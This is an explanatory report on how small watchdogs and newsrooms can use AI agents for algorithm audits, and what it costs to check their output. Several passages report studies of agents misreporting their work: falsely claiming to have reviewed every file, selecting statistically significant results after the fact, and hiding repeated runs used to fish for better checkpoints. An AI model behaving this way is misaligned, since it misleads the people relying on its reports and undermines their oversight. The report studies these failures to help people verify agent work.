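Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tested how the social network X chooses posts for different people. They had only black-box access, meaning they could see what X showed an account but not how its algorithm chose it.

The researchers wrote 14 personas based on US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of political views. They planned 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in total, and ran the accounts for 24 days starting on Election Day, November 5, 2024. Each account was meant to browse eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. Half of these sessions used the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, and half used the "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows.

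For each post, a program sent GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, a description of the persona and the post's text, author and number of likes. The model chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and browser software carried out the choice. The accounts never posted anything.

The model only picked one of four actions, and the researchers supplied all the software around it, so these were not coding agents. A coding agent could probably write much of that software today, which would make this kind of audit feasible for more groups.

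It couldn't remove the obstacles on X's side. Only 826 of the 1,120 accounts passed verification at creation, and those were active for 13 days on average. To avoid suspension, the researchers had to add human-like pauses and connect each account through an internet address in the right state. They still recorded more than 200,000 instances of a post being shown to an account.

### Separating what users do from who they appear to be

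If X shows a 60-year-old more political posts than a 25-year-old, it may be responding to their ages, or the older person may read more about politics. An auditor who compares real users can't easily tell these explanations apart.

Morosini and colleagues kept the behaviour the same and changed only what X could see. One persona, for example, was a young Black woman in Tennessee with a bachelor's degree and left-leaning views. GPT-4o received this same description for all of her accounts. A quarter of the accounts matched it. Another quarter gave X a birth date that made her at least 65, another quarter connected from Arizona, and the rest had a man's name. The researchers assigned accounts to these profiles at random. The effect of a changed profile *k* for persona *p* is then:

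effect(*p*, *k*) = E[*Y* | profile *k*, persona *p*] − E[*Y* | original profile, persona *p*]

*Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its expected (average) value. The researchers estimated the effect using the gap between the two feeds as the outcome. Suppose toxic posts make up 5 percent of "For You" and 4 percent of "Following" for accounts with the original age, but 7 and 4 percent for accounts with the older age. The gap grows from 1 to 3 percentage points, so the effect of appearing older is 2 points.

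The accounts don't need identical histories. If X shows the "older" accounts different posts, the agents will react to different things, and X may then adapt further. The changed birth date caused all of these differences, so they count as part of its effect. GPT-4o also doesn't have to imitate a young woman in Tennessee perfectly, because any constant bias in its choices affects both sets of accounts and cancels out.

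### What X showed the accounts

The researchers first compared the two feeds. The table gives the share of each kind of post in the "Following" feed and how much larger or smaller that share was in "For You".

| Type of post | Share of "Following" | Change in "For You", all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
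| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

*Not clearly different from zero.

The changes are relative, so the 39.2 percent increase in toxic posts is a rise from 3.9 to about 5.4 percent of the feed. X's algorithm gave more space to right-leaning posts whatever the persona's politics, but showed right-leaning personas fewer left-leaning posts. The last column is based on only six personas.

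Changing the apparent age, gender or location made little difference on average. Only two of 18 average effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The averages masked effects that ran in opposite directions for different personas. Of 252 effects on individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests for each type of post also pointed to real differences.

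A watchdog could therefore report that X seemed to respond to these signals, but not that it showed more toxic posts to a particular group, such as older women in Texas. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory because each combination of persona and profile had at most 20 accounts. One persona's new location was also in the same state as the old one, and since the accounts' internet addresses matched only the state, X may not have seen any change.

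The comparison between feeds has other weaknesses. GPT-4o opened the replies to 57 percent of posts, which few people would do, and this may have affected what X showed next. All the accounts were new, and the election made the period unusual. The results also describe the feed as it was two years ago.

### Volunteers, scripts and the cost of an audit

Volunteers behave realistically because they are real users, but an auditor can't change a volunteer's age or erase their history on the platform. Scripted accounts are easier to control, but their fixed rules make them predictable, and researchers often use a different script for each type of user, so behaviour and identity change together. Agents react to the content of each post while following the same instructions throughout, which gives an auditor some of the realism of volunteers and most of the control of scripts.

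Morosini and colleagues don't report what their audit cost. The agents made about 243,000 decisions, each requiring a call to GPT-4o, which would total about 243 million tokens if each call used 1,000. The researchers also used commercial services for internet addresses and disposable email accounts, and consulted a law clinic. The paper appeared 19 months after the last browsing session, so collecting the data took only a small part of the total time. Coding agents might shorten the analysis, but they wouldn't shorten a 24-day test.

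A small study can recruit volunteers for little money. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students used a browser extension to report on their own ChatGPT conversations for two weeks. They sent in 206 reports, and their only payment was a raffle for six $50 gift cards. That is about $1.50 a report, not counting the time of the two researchers who read and classified every usable conversation.

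The students also showed whether the answers met a real need, which invented personas can't do. They rated their satisfaction at 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet 23.1 percent of the conversations failed to achieve what the student wanted. An auditor who wants to know whether a benefits chatbot helps claimants would learn more from a few dozen claimants than from a thousand agents.

### Official audits that did not simulate users

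The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four of the first audit reports. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok.

EY and KPMG both used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and checking that a setting exists. EY accepted users' stated ages when deciding whether Meta knew which users were minors. It wrote that YouTube classified minors and adults with reasonable accuracy, but published no accuracy figure. KPMG admitted that it lacked the evidence to say whether TikTok's controls had changed recommendations throughout the period. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted gaps in its evidence, while the other platforms received positive conclusions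 despite similar gaps.

Solarova and colleagues recommend tests that simulate users. In an earlier test they cite, TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it recommended with "You commented on similar videos", although the test accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations would have missed that these explanations were false.

Small watchdogs can therefore produce evidence that much larger audit firms have left out of their reports. How much the firms left out is less certain, because Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions, and the confidential parts may describe further tests.

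### Coding agents that write evaluations

An evaluation needs test cases, a definition of success and a program that applies that definition. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a coding agent can produce the definition and the program. The researchers, at Amazon's cloud computing division, collected 20 AI agents that did jobs such as searching for hotels, processing medical documents and planning trips. They asked Claude Code to write two evaluations of each agent, one from a general request and one from specific requirements.

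An evaluation counted as working only if it ran without errors on the first attempt and gave a meaningful result. One that gave every agent the same score or ran on invented data did not count. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

| How the model wrote the evaluation | Working evaluations out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Single prompt, no tools | 7 (17.5%) |
| Coding agent with the source code only | 24 (60%) |
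| Coding agent with source code and activity logs | 14 (35%) |
| The same, but planning first | 12 (30%) |
| The same, with planning and written evaluation know-how | 26 (65%) |

The know-how consisted of step-by-step instructions, templates with reusable code, and up-to-date documentation for the software the evaluation used. The instructions included choosing a few measures that each captured a different aspect of behaviour, and building a minimal version first.

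Without the documentation, only 20 percent of the evaluations worked, fewer than with no know-how at all. The agent often used names and commands that the software no longer accepted.

Some of the evaluations behind the 60 percent result for source code alone used small stand-in tests instead of the agent's real behaviour, so that result is weaker than its closeness to the 65 percent suggests. The logs recorded what each agent had done, but their complicated format caused many of the errors.

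Without help, the coding agent also tended to measure the wrong things. In one case, it scored travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so a sentence saying a museum was closed could earn as much credit as a detailed plan for visiting it. In another, its plan called for experts to rate answers from 1 to 5, but its program only looked for keywords. It wrote about 1,900 lines of code per evaluation when it planned first, compared with 289 when it had the know-how.

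Newer models would probably do better without help. Nine of the 14 failures that remained with the know-how came from one incompatibility with a software library, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5 percent. Amazon built both the tool and the benchmark. In a blind comparison, three human experts preferred the evaluations written with the know-how 79.5 percent of the time, which supports the result but doesn't show that those evaluations were good enough to publish.

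### Testing without an evaluation specialist

In this study, a specialist's knowledge could be written down and reused, which is encouraging for small groups. Amazon has published its toolkit, so a campaign group can start from instructions that others have already tested. One experienced evaluator could also write guidance for a network of watchdogs, for example on testing chatbots that give advice about welfare benefits.

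Knowing the subject also helps somewhat. When the researchers stated exactly what they wanted to measure, the unaided agent that had logs but didn't plan first succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, averaged over two models.

The more serious danger is that a broken program can produce what looks like a real finding. The agent that planned first often wrote programs that ran without crashing but scored everything as zero because they misread the logs. A group without a specialist might conclude that a company's chatbot had failed every test, when the program had never read its answers. The group would catch this mistake if it ran the program on a few answers it already knew to be good or bad.

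Limiting an audit to one measure also helps. When the researchers asked for one measure, the unaided agent succeeded in 50 to 55 percent of cases, close to the 60 percent it achieved with the know-how. With five measures, its success rate fell to 30 to 40 percent, compared with 65 percent with the know-how. A group with no specialist could therefore start with a single question, such as whether a chatbot states the correct deadline for an appeal.

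Outsiders will often have less information than the agent had in this study, because companies rarely give campaign groups a product's source code and a log of every step. The results apply more directly to open-source systems and to evaluators who have the developer's cooperation.

### Measuring bias with fewer queries

Auditors who test a model for bias may need thousands of queries, and they have to repeat the test whenever the model changes. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAFA, a method designed to reduce the number of queries. It is intended for groups with few resources, such as civil society organizations, journalists and academics.

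BAFA measures how much better a model ranks cases for one group of people than for another. In hate speech detection, the score for a group is the probability that the model rates a random hateful comment about that group above a random harmless one. If the score is 0.95 for comments about one group and 0.81 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14. The method estimates this gap in four steps:

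1. The auditor sends the model a small, balanced sample of comments and records its ratings.
2. BAFA trains two small language models on the auditor's own computer. Both must roughly reproduce the ratings seen so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. The auditor queries the real model about the comments on which the two small models disagree most, since those answers should narrow the range fastest.
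4. The process repeats until the largest and smallest plausible gaps are close enough together, and the midpoint is the estimate.

The researchers first tried this on a hate speech detector they had deliberately biased. BAFA needed 144 queries on average to bring the error within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. With 6,000 queries, an auditor could examine about 40 such gaps instead of one.

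The saving was smaller on a commercial model. When GPT-4.1-mini was used to infer people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries to measure the gap between men and women, compared with 1,748 for ordinary sampling. If the auditor accepted an error of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 queries and ordinary sampling needed 212. For roughly the first hundred queries, BAFA was less accurate than ordinary sampling.

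The real gaps in that test were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could hide the smallest of them or make them look twice as large. BAFA's reported range is also not guaranteed to hold when the small models differ greatly from the one under test.

Small groups also face practical obstacles. The auditor needs examples with known correct answers and group membership, about 50,000 in each of these tests. Training the small models repeatedly also takes a lot of computing time on specialized chips. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping groups that have little money, and they describe BAFA as a research prototype that still needs an interface auditors can use. A coding agent could help a group adapt the published code, but it could not supply the labelled examples or the chips. For now, BAFA is most useful to an auditor who has computing power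 but faces a strict limit on queries.

### Transluce's tools for reading test results

Testing an AI agent produces long transcripts of everything it did, often more than a small team can read. Transluce's tool, Docent, uses language models to read them. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, users can now call Docent from inside Claude Code or Cursor and ask a question in plain language, such as why a new model does worse than the previous one.

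Docent then selects the relevant runs, compares failures with successes and writes a report that cites the transcripts behind each claim. It also produces a plan showing which transcripts it will read and how it has interpreted the question, so a user can check whether its definition of "failure" is right. Each step of the analysis can cite only the material it received directly, so if the last step works from summaries, it can't cite the original transcripts. A watchdog that wants to quote evidence should include the original transcripts in the final step.

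Docent has the clearest record of use by independent evaluators of any tool in this area. Besides METR, the users Transluce lists are the AI safety organizations Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Palisade Research, along with government evaluators and university laboratories. A pre-release analysis of Anthropic's Claude 4 models also used Docent. Transluce's list comes from an appeal to donors and doesn't show how much each organization uses the tool or how much time it saves. It includes no newsrooms or campaign groups.

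Transluce has also trained AI models to search for prompts that make another model behave in unexpected ways. Using these investigator models, Transluce found that some open-weight models could recommend self-harm to users. An automated investigator can try far more prompts than a person testing a chatbot by hand, who may never find the right one. Such a search can show that a behaviour exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

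### Little evidence from audit groups themselves

University researchers carried out the X audit and designed BAFA, and Amazon staff ran the study of automated evaluations. There is much less evidence of small audit groups using coding agents in their own investigations. Two obvious candidates for such work are AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates platforms' algorithms, but neither appears to have published an account of using a coding agent in an audit.

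Auditors may be using coding agents without reporting it. Audit reports usually describe how a group collected and analysed its data, not whether a person or an agent wrote the code, and an investigation that began with a coding agent in 2026 may not have been published yet. Some audit work depends on evidence that an agent can't collect. For example, AlgorithmWatch has published an investigation of the Georgian government's use of Russian facial recognition software against demonstrators. An agent might help trace the contracts in such a case, but auditors would still need the demonstrators' own accounts of what happened to them.

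Newsrooms have been more open about their methods. In an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, a team from BBC Eye, the BBC's investigative unit, describes building Haystack, a system of several AI agents, with computational journalists from Stanford University. The team used it to find and analyse social media posts for an investigation of nationalist vigilantes in Russia. Haystack did not examine how a platform's algorithm had promoted the posts, and the BBC has far more staff than most audit groups.

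## The cost of checking what an agent produces

Before a watchdog publishes anything an agent has produced, a person has to take the time to confirm that it is correct. This is a heavier burden for watchdogs than for most users of coding agents, because watchdogs make public claims about powerful people and companies that have good reason to look for mistakes. One error can discredit the accurate findings around it. A false accusation can also bring a defamation suit that a small group can't afford to defend, even if it would win.

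ProPublica found mistakes in a list that Senator Ted Cruz released of more than 3,400 science grants he considered "woke". With help from a language model, its reporters found a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved, apparently listed because the application contained the words "diversify" and "female". ProPublica's article focused on the list's errors, and a company could similarly draw attention to errors in a watchdog's list of faulty AI products. The model saved the reporters reading time, but ProPublica's staff still had to confirm every detail of their own article and call every person and agency it named.

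### A health dashboard built in a week

Jaemark Tordecilla, a Philippine journalist and former editor-in-chief, used Claude Code and Codex to turn his country's 2025 health survey into a website of maps, charts and short written insights. News coverage of the survey had mostly reported only the fertility rate. Tordecilla wrote for the Reuters Institute that building the site took one week, much of it spent finding and fixing mistakes.

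Some of the agent's mistakes were easy to see. Iloilo City lies inside Iloilo province but has its own government, so the agent left it off the province's map. Tordecilla gave the agent a list of all such cities, but it then repeatedly drew them in the sea. Getting the maps right took a day.

Another fault in the code kept Tordecilla's corrections to one page from taking effect. The agents had written two separate programs for drawing the page's map, and the agent was editing one while the website used the other. He then had the agents reorganize the project so that each page had its own script for extracting data from the official spreadsheet and a plain table for checking the result. The agents copied most figures accurately but sometimes left out a table's notes, which can matter if a note warns that a figure rests on very few respondents.

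The written insights were harder to check, so Tordecilla set up another agent as a fact-checker. When its runs got long, it began citing wrong values that were near the right ones in the data, or fields that only looked like the source. He then required every piece of evidence to give its exact location in the data and the exact value there. Ordinary programs tested whether it did, and he threw out any result that failed and reran the check from the start.

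The fact-checker, itself an agent, rated 258 of the 273 blocks of text as supported, 12 as mostly supported, two as partly supported and one as unsupported. But the programs behind it could confirm only that a cited value existed, not that the sentence followed from it. Tordecilla found that the ratings made his manual checking easier, but he doesn't report how often he disagreed with them.

### What a spot check misses

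Checking all 273 blocks by hand at ten minutes each would take about 45 hours, longer than many people's working week. A busy editor might check a random 30 instead, which would take five hours.

If the agent's ratings are right, the chance that those 30 include the one unsupported block is 30/273, or 11 percent. The chance that they include at least one of the three worst blocks is:

1 − (243/273 × 242/272 × 241/271) ≈ 0.30

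The editor would need to check 172 blocks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those three. The same chance of finding the single unsupported block would require checking 260, which is nearly all of them.

A spot check is much better at showing that a whole collection is unreliable. The same sample of 30 has about an 83 percent chance of including at least one of the 15 blocks that the agent rated as less than fully supported. But a clean sample proves little, because even if 24 of the 273 blocks were bad, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Even one missed block could matter to a watchdog if it names a company.

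### Agents' accounts of their own work

An editor could save time by relying on an agent's description of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such descriptions from 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as a billing program or a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full.

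In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw one distinctive line. In 53 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27 percent it didn't mention the gap. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

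Incomplete reading is especially dangerous when an agent claims that something is absent. If it reports that none of 300 contracts has a penalty clause, the claim is unreliable unless the agent read all 300.

Numbers in an agent's report can also be real but describe something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers from 18 research papers written by agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for each number accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misplaced ones. In a newsroom, an agent might report a contractor's payments for 2022 as those for 2023, and a search of the spreadsheet would find the figure and appear to confirm it.

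The papers came from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents attempt open scientific problems and an AI judge checks whether each paper matches the work the agent did. All 15 papers by Fable 5 failed this check. Newer models did better, with Claude Opus 5.5 passing on four of its 15 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 11. The exact rates depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried a second judge on 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first.

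### Choosing among many analyses

A report's conclusion can be wrong even when every number in it is correct, if the agent chose what to report after seeing the results. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, but this interpretation holds only if the analysis was chosen in advance. Suppose an agent looks for bias in a welfare algorithm across five age groups, two sexes and ten regions. If the algorithm is unbiased, about five of the 100 combinations will still look significant by chance. The agent can test all of them in minutes and report only the most striking one.

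In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often this happens. They invented data on an employment programme that had 2,000 participants and no effect on any of 18 outcome measures. They then asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study.

| Model | Runs that reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% |
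| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

A test chosen in advance would have found an effect about 5 percent of the time. Luna did much the same on data from three published economics studies in which the researchers had made sure there was no real effect.

The agents' code was sound. When the researchers ran Luna's finished programs on fresh data, the programs gave significant results only 4 to 6 percent of the time, as they should. Someone who read the final script would have found nothing wrong with it. Some agents tried to adjust for the number of analyses they had run, but the adjustment failed because they had also chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

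Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on being able to run an agent again from the beginning, which nobody can do with a human analyst:

1. Keep the agent's final analysis program, and run it on many random subsets of the data.
2. Sort the subsets into those where the result looks at least as strong as the original and those where it looks weaker.
3. Start the agent afresh on subsets of each kind, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.
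4. Divide how often it chooses that analysis when the result looks strong by how often it chooses it overall, and multiply the original p-value by this ratio.

In one example, they wrote to Luna posing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a policy brief with "the most compelling finding" on immigration and support for welfare. Luna tested six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.012. In the reruns, it chose the same analysis 15.8 percent of the time when the result looked strong and about 6.5 percent of the time overall. The ratio of those two rates is 2.42, so the corrected p-value is 0.030, which is still statistically significant. In the invented employment data, the typical ratio was 17 to 19, which would raise a p-value of 0.01 to nearly 0.2.

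Few small watchdogs could use this method routinely. The think-tank example took 1,000 reruns, and another on minimum wages took 3,000. The correction also assumes that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran. The researchers call this assumption "trust your agent", and the study of incomplete reviews gives reason to doubt it. The correction doesn't cover cases where a reporter changes the instructions after seeing early results, as Ottaviani and most other journalists have done when working with agents.

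A less demanding safeguard is to write down the question, the outcome and the groups to compare before the agent opens the data. A group that doesn't know what it is looking for can let the agent explore half of the data, then test its best finding once on the other half. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that both approaches restrict what an agent can discover. This matters less to a watchdog that starts with a specific accusation. Splitting a small dataset may also leave too few cases to support a conclusion.

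Choosing a more careful model is less dependable. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its most significant result and showed no sign of selecting for significance. But in 74 percent of the employment runs, it reported effects that didn't exist.

### When experts examine the finished work

Model evaluators face a similar problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

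Both write-ups suggested more success than the agents had achieved. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch AI's researchers therefore had to check every result. An evaluator that asked an agent to test a developer's model could publish an inflated score in the same way.

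*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that honest reporting by agents doesn't remove the need for an expert. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, and a review of their logs found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents also dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

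The papers' original authors still rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that it was impossible. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

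The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The sample was also small, only two papers, because each review took an expert days. A watchdog that hands a whole investigation to an agent may need the same kind of expert for just as long, and may have only one such person.

Newer models have not removed this burden. Epoch AI has since graded agents on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects, by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Someone still has to check their work to find where it falls short.

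### Ways to make checking cheaper

A group can cut its checking work most by publishing less of what the agent produces. If it uses an agent to search 10,000 records and then publishes three findings, it has to verify only those three. ProPublica, working with *The Salt Lake Tribune*, similarly used AI to pick out disciplinary reports about sexual misconduct by mental health professionals in Utah. Two reporters then checked each selected report against licensing records. This kind of check removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the AI missed. A newsroom can therefore report "at least" a certain number of cases, but it can't give a total unless someone also checks a sample of the rejected reports.

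Having the agent write a script is safer than having it read records and type out the figures, because a person can check the script's rules, as Schaul did with the federal inventories. But a script will apply a wrong rule consistently, and people who build something with an agent often understand it poorly. A reporter who can't read code can work out twenty records by hand and compare the results with the script's. Neither check shows which analyses the agent tried and dropped.

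Exact source pointers shorten each check, because the reader can go straight to the right cell or page. To catch a real number attached to the wrong claim, the reader also has to compare the year, the unit and the name. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for this kind of match in the surrounding text. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but it approved only about a quarter of the numbers tested. Most of the rest were also traceable, but a newsroom would still have to check them all by hand. Pointers also don't show what the agent missed, such as a contract amendment it never opened.

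An agent can also keep a log of doubtful cases, such as illegible scans or two suppliers with nearly the same name, so that people can focus on checking those. ProPublica similarly told its model not to guess when unsure. The log will leave out any mistake that the agent didn't recognize as doubtful. The automatic record of which files the agent opened is a better way to find skipped files, and a short program can compare it with the full list. But the record shows only that the agent opened a file, not that it read the relevant page.

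A second AI system can do some of the checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested such systems on economics papers that each contained one known error. The best models found about 30 percent of the errors in early 2025 and 99 percent by July 2026, while the price of finding half of them fell about 90-fold in a year. The systems did worse when a paper contained several errors, and their confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

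## Developers' advantage in models, computing power and test budgets

AI developers also have to check what their agents produce, but they have far more people to do it than small watchdogs do. They use agents on their own code and experiments, sometimes running them on models that outsiders can't buy yet. They can also test those models without paying retail prices.

### What Anthropic's staff gained in 2025

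In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of staff using Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28 percent of their work and that it had made them 20 percent more productive. About one in seven believed Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

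The answers were not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that sells the tool, and programmers in METR's first trial had misjudged similar gains. But the company's records also show a gain. After its engineers adopted Claude Code, each merged 67 percent more code changes a day into the company's shared code.

Staff estimated that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. Some of this work was optional, such as building interactive dashboards, and resembled METR's Cadillac tasks. But the team that handles the first stage of training used more than half of its Claude Code sessions to build new features, often to run extra experiments. Extra experiments can lead to a better model, so this work may be worth a lot to a developer.

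More than half of the respondents said they could fully hand over at most 20 percent of their work. They preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check, and several worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude.

### How much code AI now writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put the figure above 90 percent if scripts and experimental code are included. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

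These shares depend heavily on what a company counts. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended an earlier claim of 90 percent, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote only about half of the merged lines. The share was probably closer to 90 percent if any useful code was counted, including scripts that staff ran once.

The amount of code is an even less reliable guide to productivity. Anthropic warned that its eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly overstated the real gain. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the two figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter.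 Useful work is unlikely to have grown that fast, so the code may have become longer or the company may have changed how it counts.

The staff's own estimates are lower. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much as without AI, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. The closest comparable figure in METR's survey of technical workers is a median speed gain of three times. Anthropic's researchers may therefore be ahead of other heavy users, but by much less than the code figures suggest.

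The gains are largest in work that a computer can check, and a newsroom has no equivalent check for whether an accusation is fair. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

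### Models that outsiders can't use

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release, and the company's charts show this period separately. The delay before outsiders get access puts them at a disadvantage.

First, it leaves them with weaker agents for their own work. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. If the rise was steady, a group using models two months behind would have had a success rate about 17 points lower. That gap matters little to a reporter merging spreadsheets, which public models already do well, but it matters more to an evaluator who needs an agent's help to design tests hard enough for the newest model.

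Second, outsiders who test the public version learn little about a stronger model the company uses internally. By the time they can test that model, it may have been writing the developer's code for weeks. For example, the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face couldn't query the main model involved. The public and internal versions may also differ in their safeguards or tools.

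Tests of a model's public version still provide good evidence about what customers are using. A watchdog investigating a chatbot's medical advice needs to test that version, because it is the one patients talk to. Lack of access to non-public versions is a bigger problem for questions about what a developer can do privately, such as how much of its research it could automate.

### More models to examine

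Developers also release models faster than most outsiders can study them. On November 18, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, Google would release about 30 models a year. METR's progress report for the three months to February 2026 listed only five recently measured models.

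An audit of Gemini 4 Carbon may not hold for its successor, Neon, even though Neon scored only one point higher on Artificial Analysis' overall index, because a model can change in one area and not in others. Results can also vary between settings of the same model, so an auditor who tested one setting could easily be wrong about another. On a visual reasoning test called GDP.pdf, Neon scored 33.4 percent at its "high" effort setting but 28.0 percent at the higher "xhigh" setting.

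Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, published its scores for ability, speed and price on the day of the release. Outsiders can therefore keep up when they run the same automated tests on every model. But an investigation into whether a model harms a particular group of users takes longer to design and can't always be repeated the same way on the next model.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They describe ways automation could narrow the gap. For example, agents leave detailed logs, and researchers who spend less time on routine coding could spend more on checking. But automated researchers also produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, and companies may employ fewer people who understand the work. Chan and colleagues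 focus mainly on research inside companies, where outsiders see very little of the agents' logs.

Anthropic warned in a filing, Europa Press reports, that its progress could outrun its ability to measure it because the relevant data arrive late. The company might therefore recognize a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. A watchdog that has to wait for Anthropic to publish those data would find out even later.

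### What it costs to test an agent

Testing a chatbot can be cheap because each question needs only one answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and the tester pays for every step. The EvalEval Coalition, an AI evaluation group, collected testing costs in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, April 2026).

One of its main examples is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. Its organizers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). That averages less than $2 a run, but costs varied widely. Testing one agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829.

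PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One evaluation costs about $9,500, including roughly $8,000 for the agent's tokens and $1,320 for an AI judge to grade the work. Most of the rest pays for the chips the agent uses to run its experiments.

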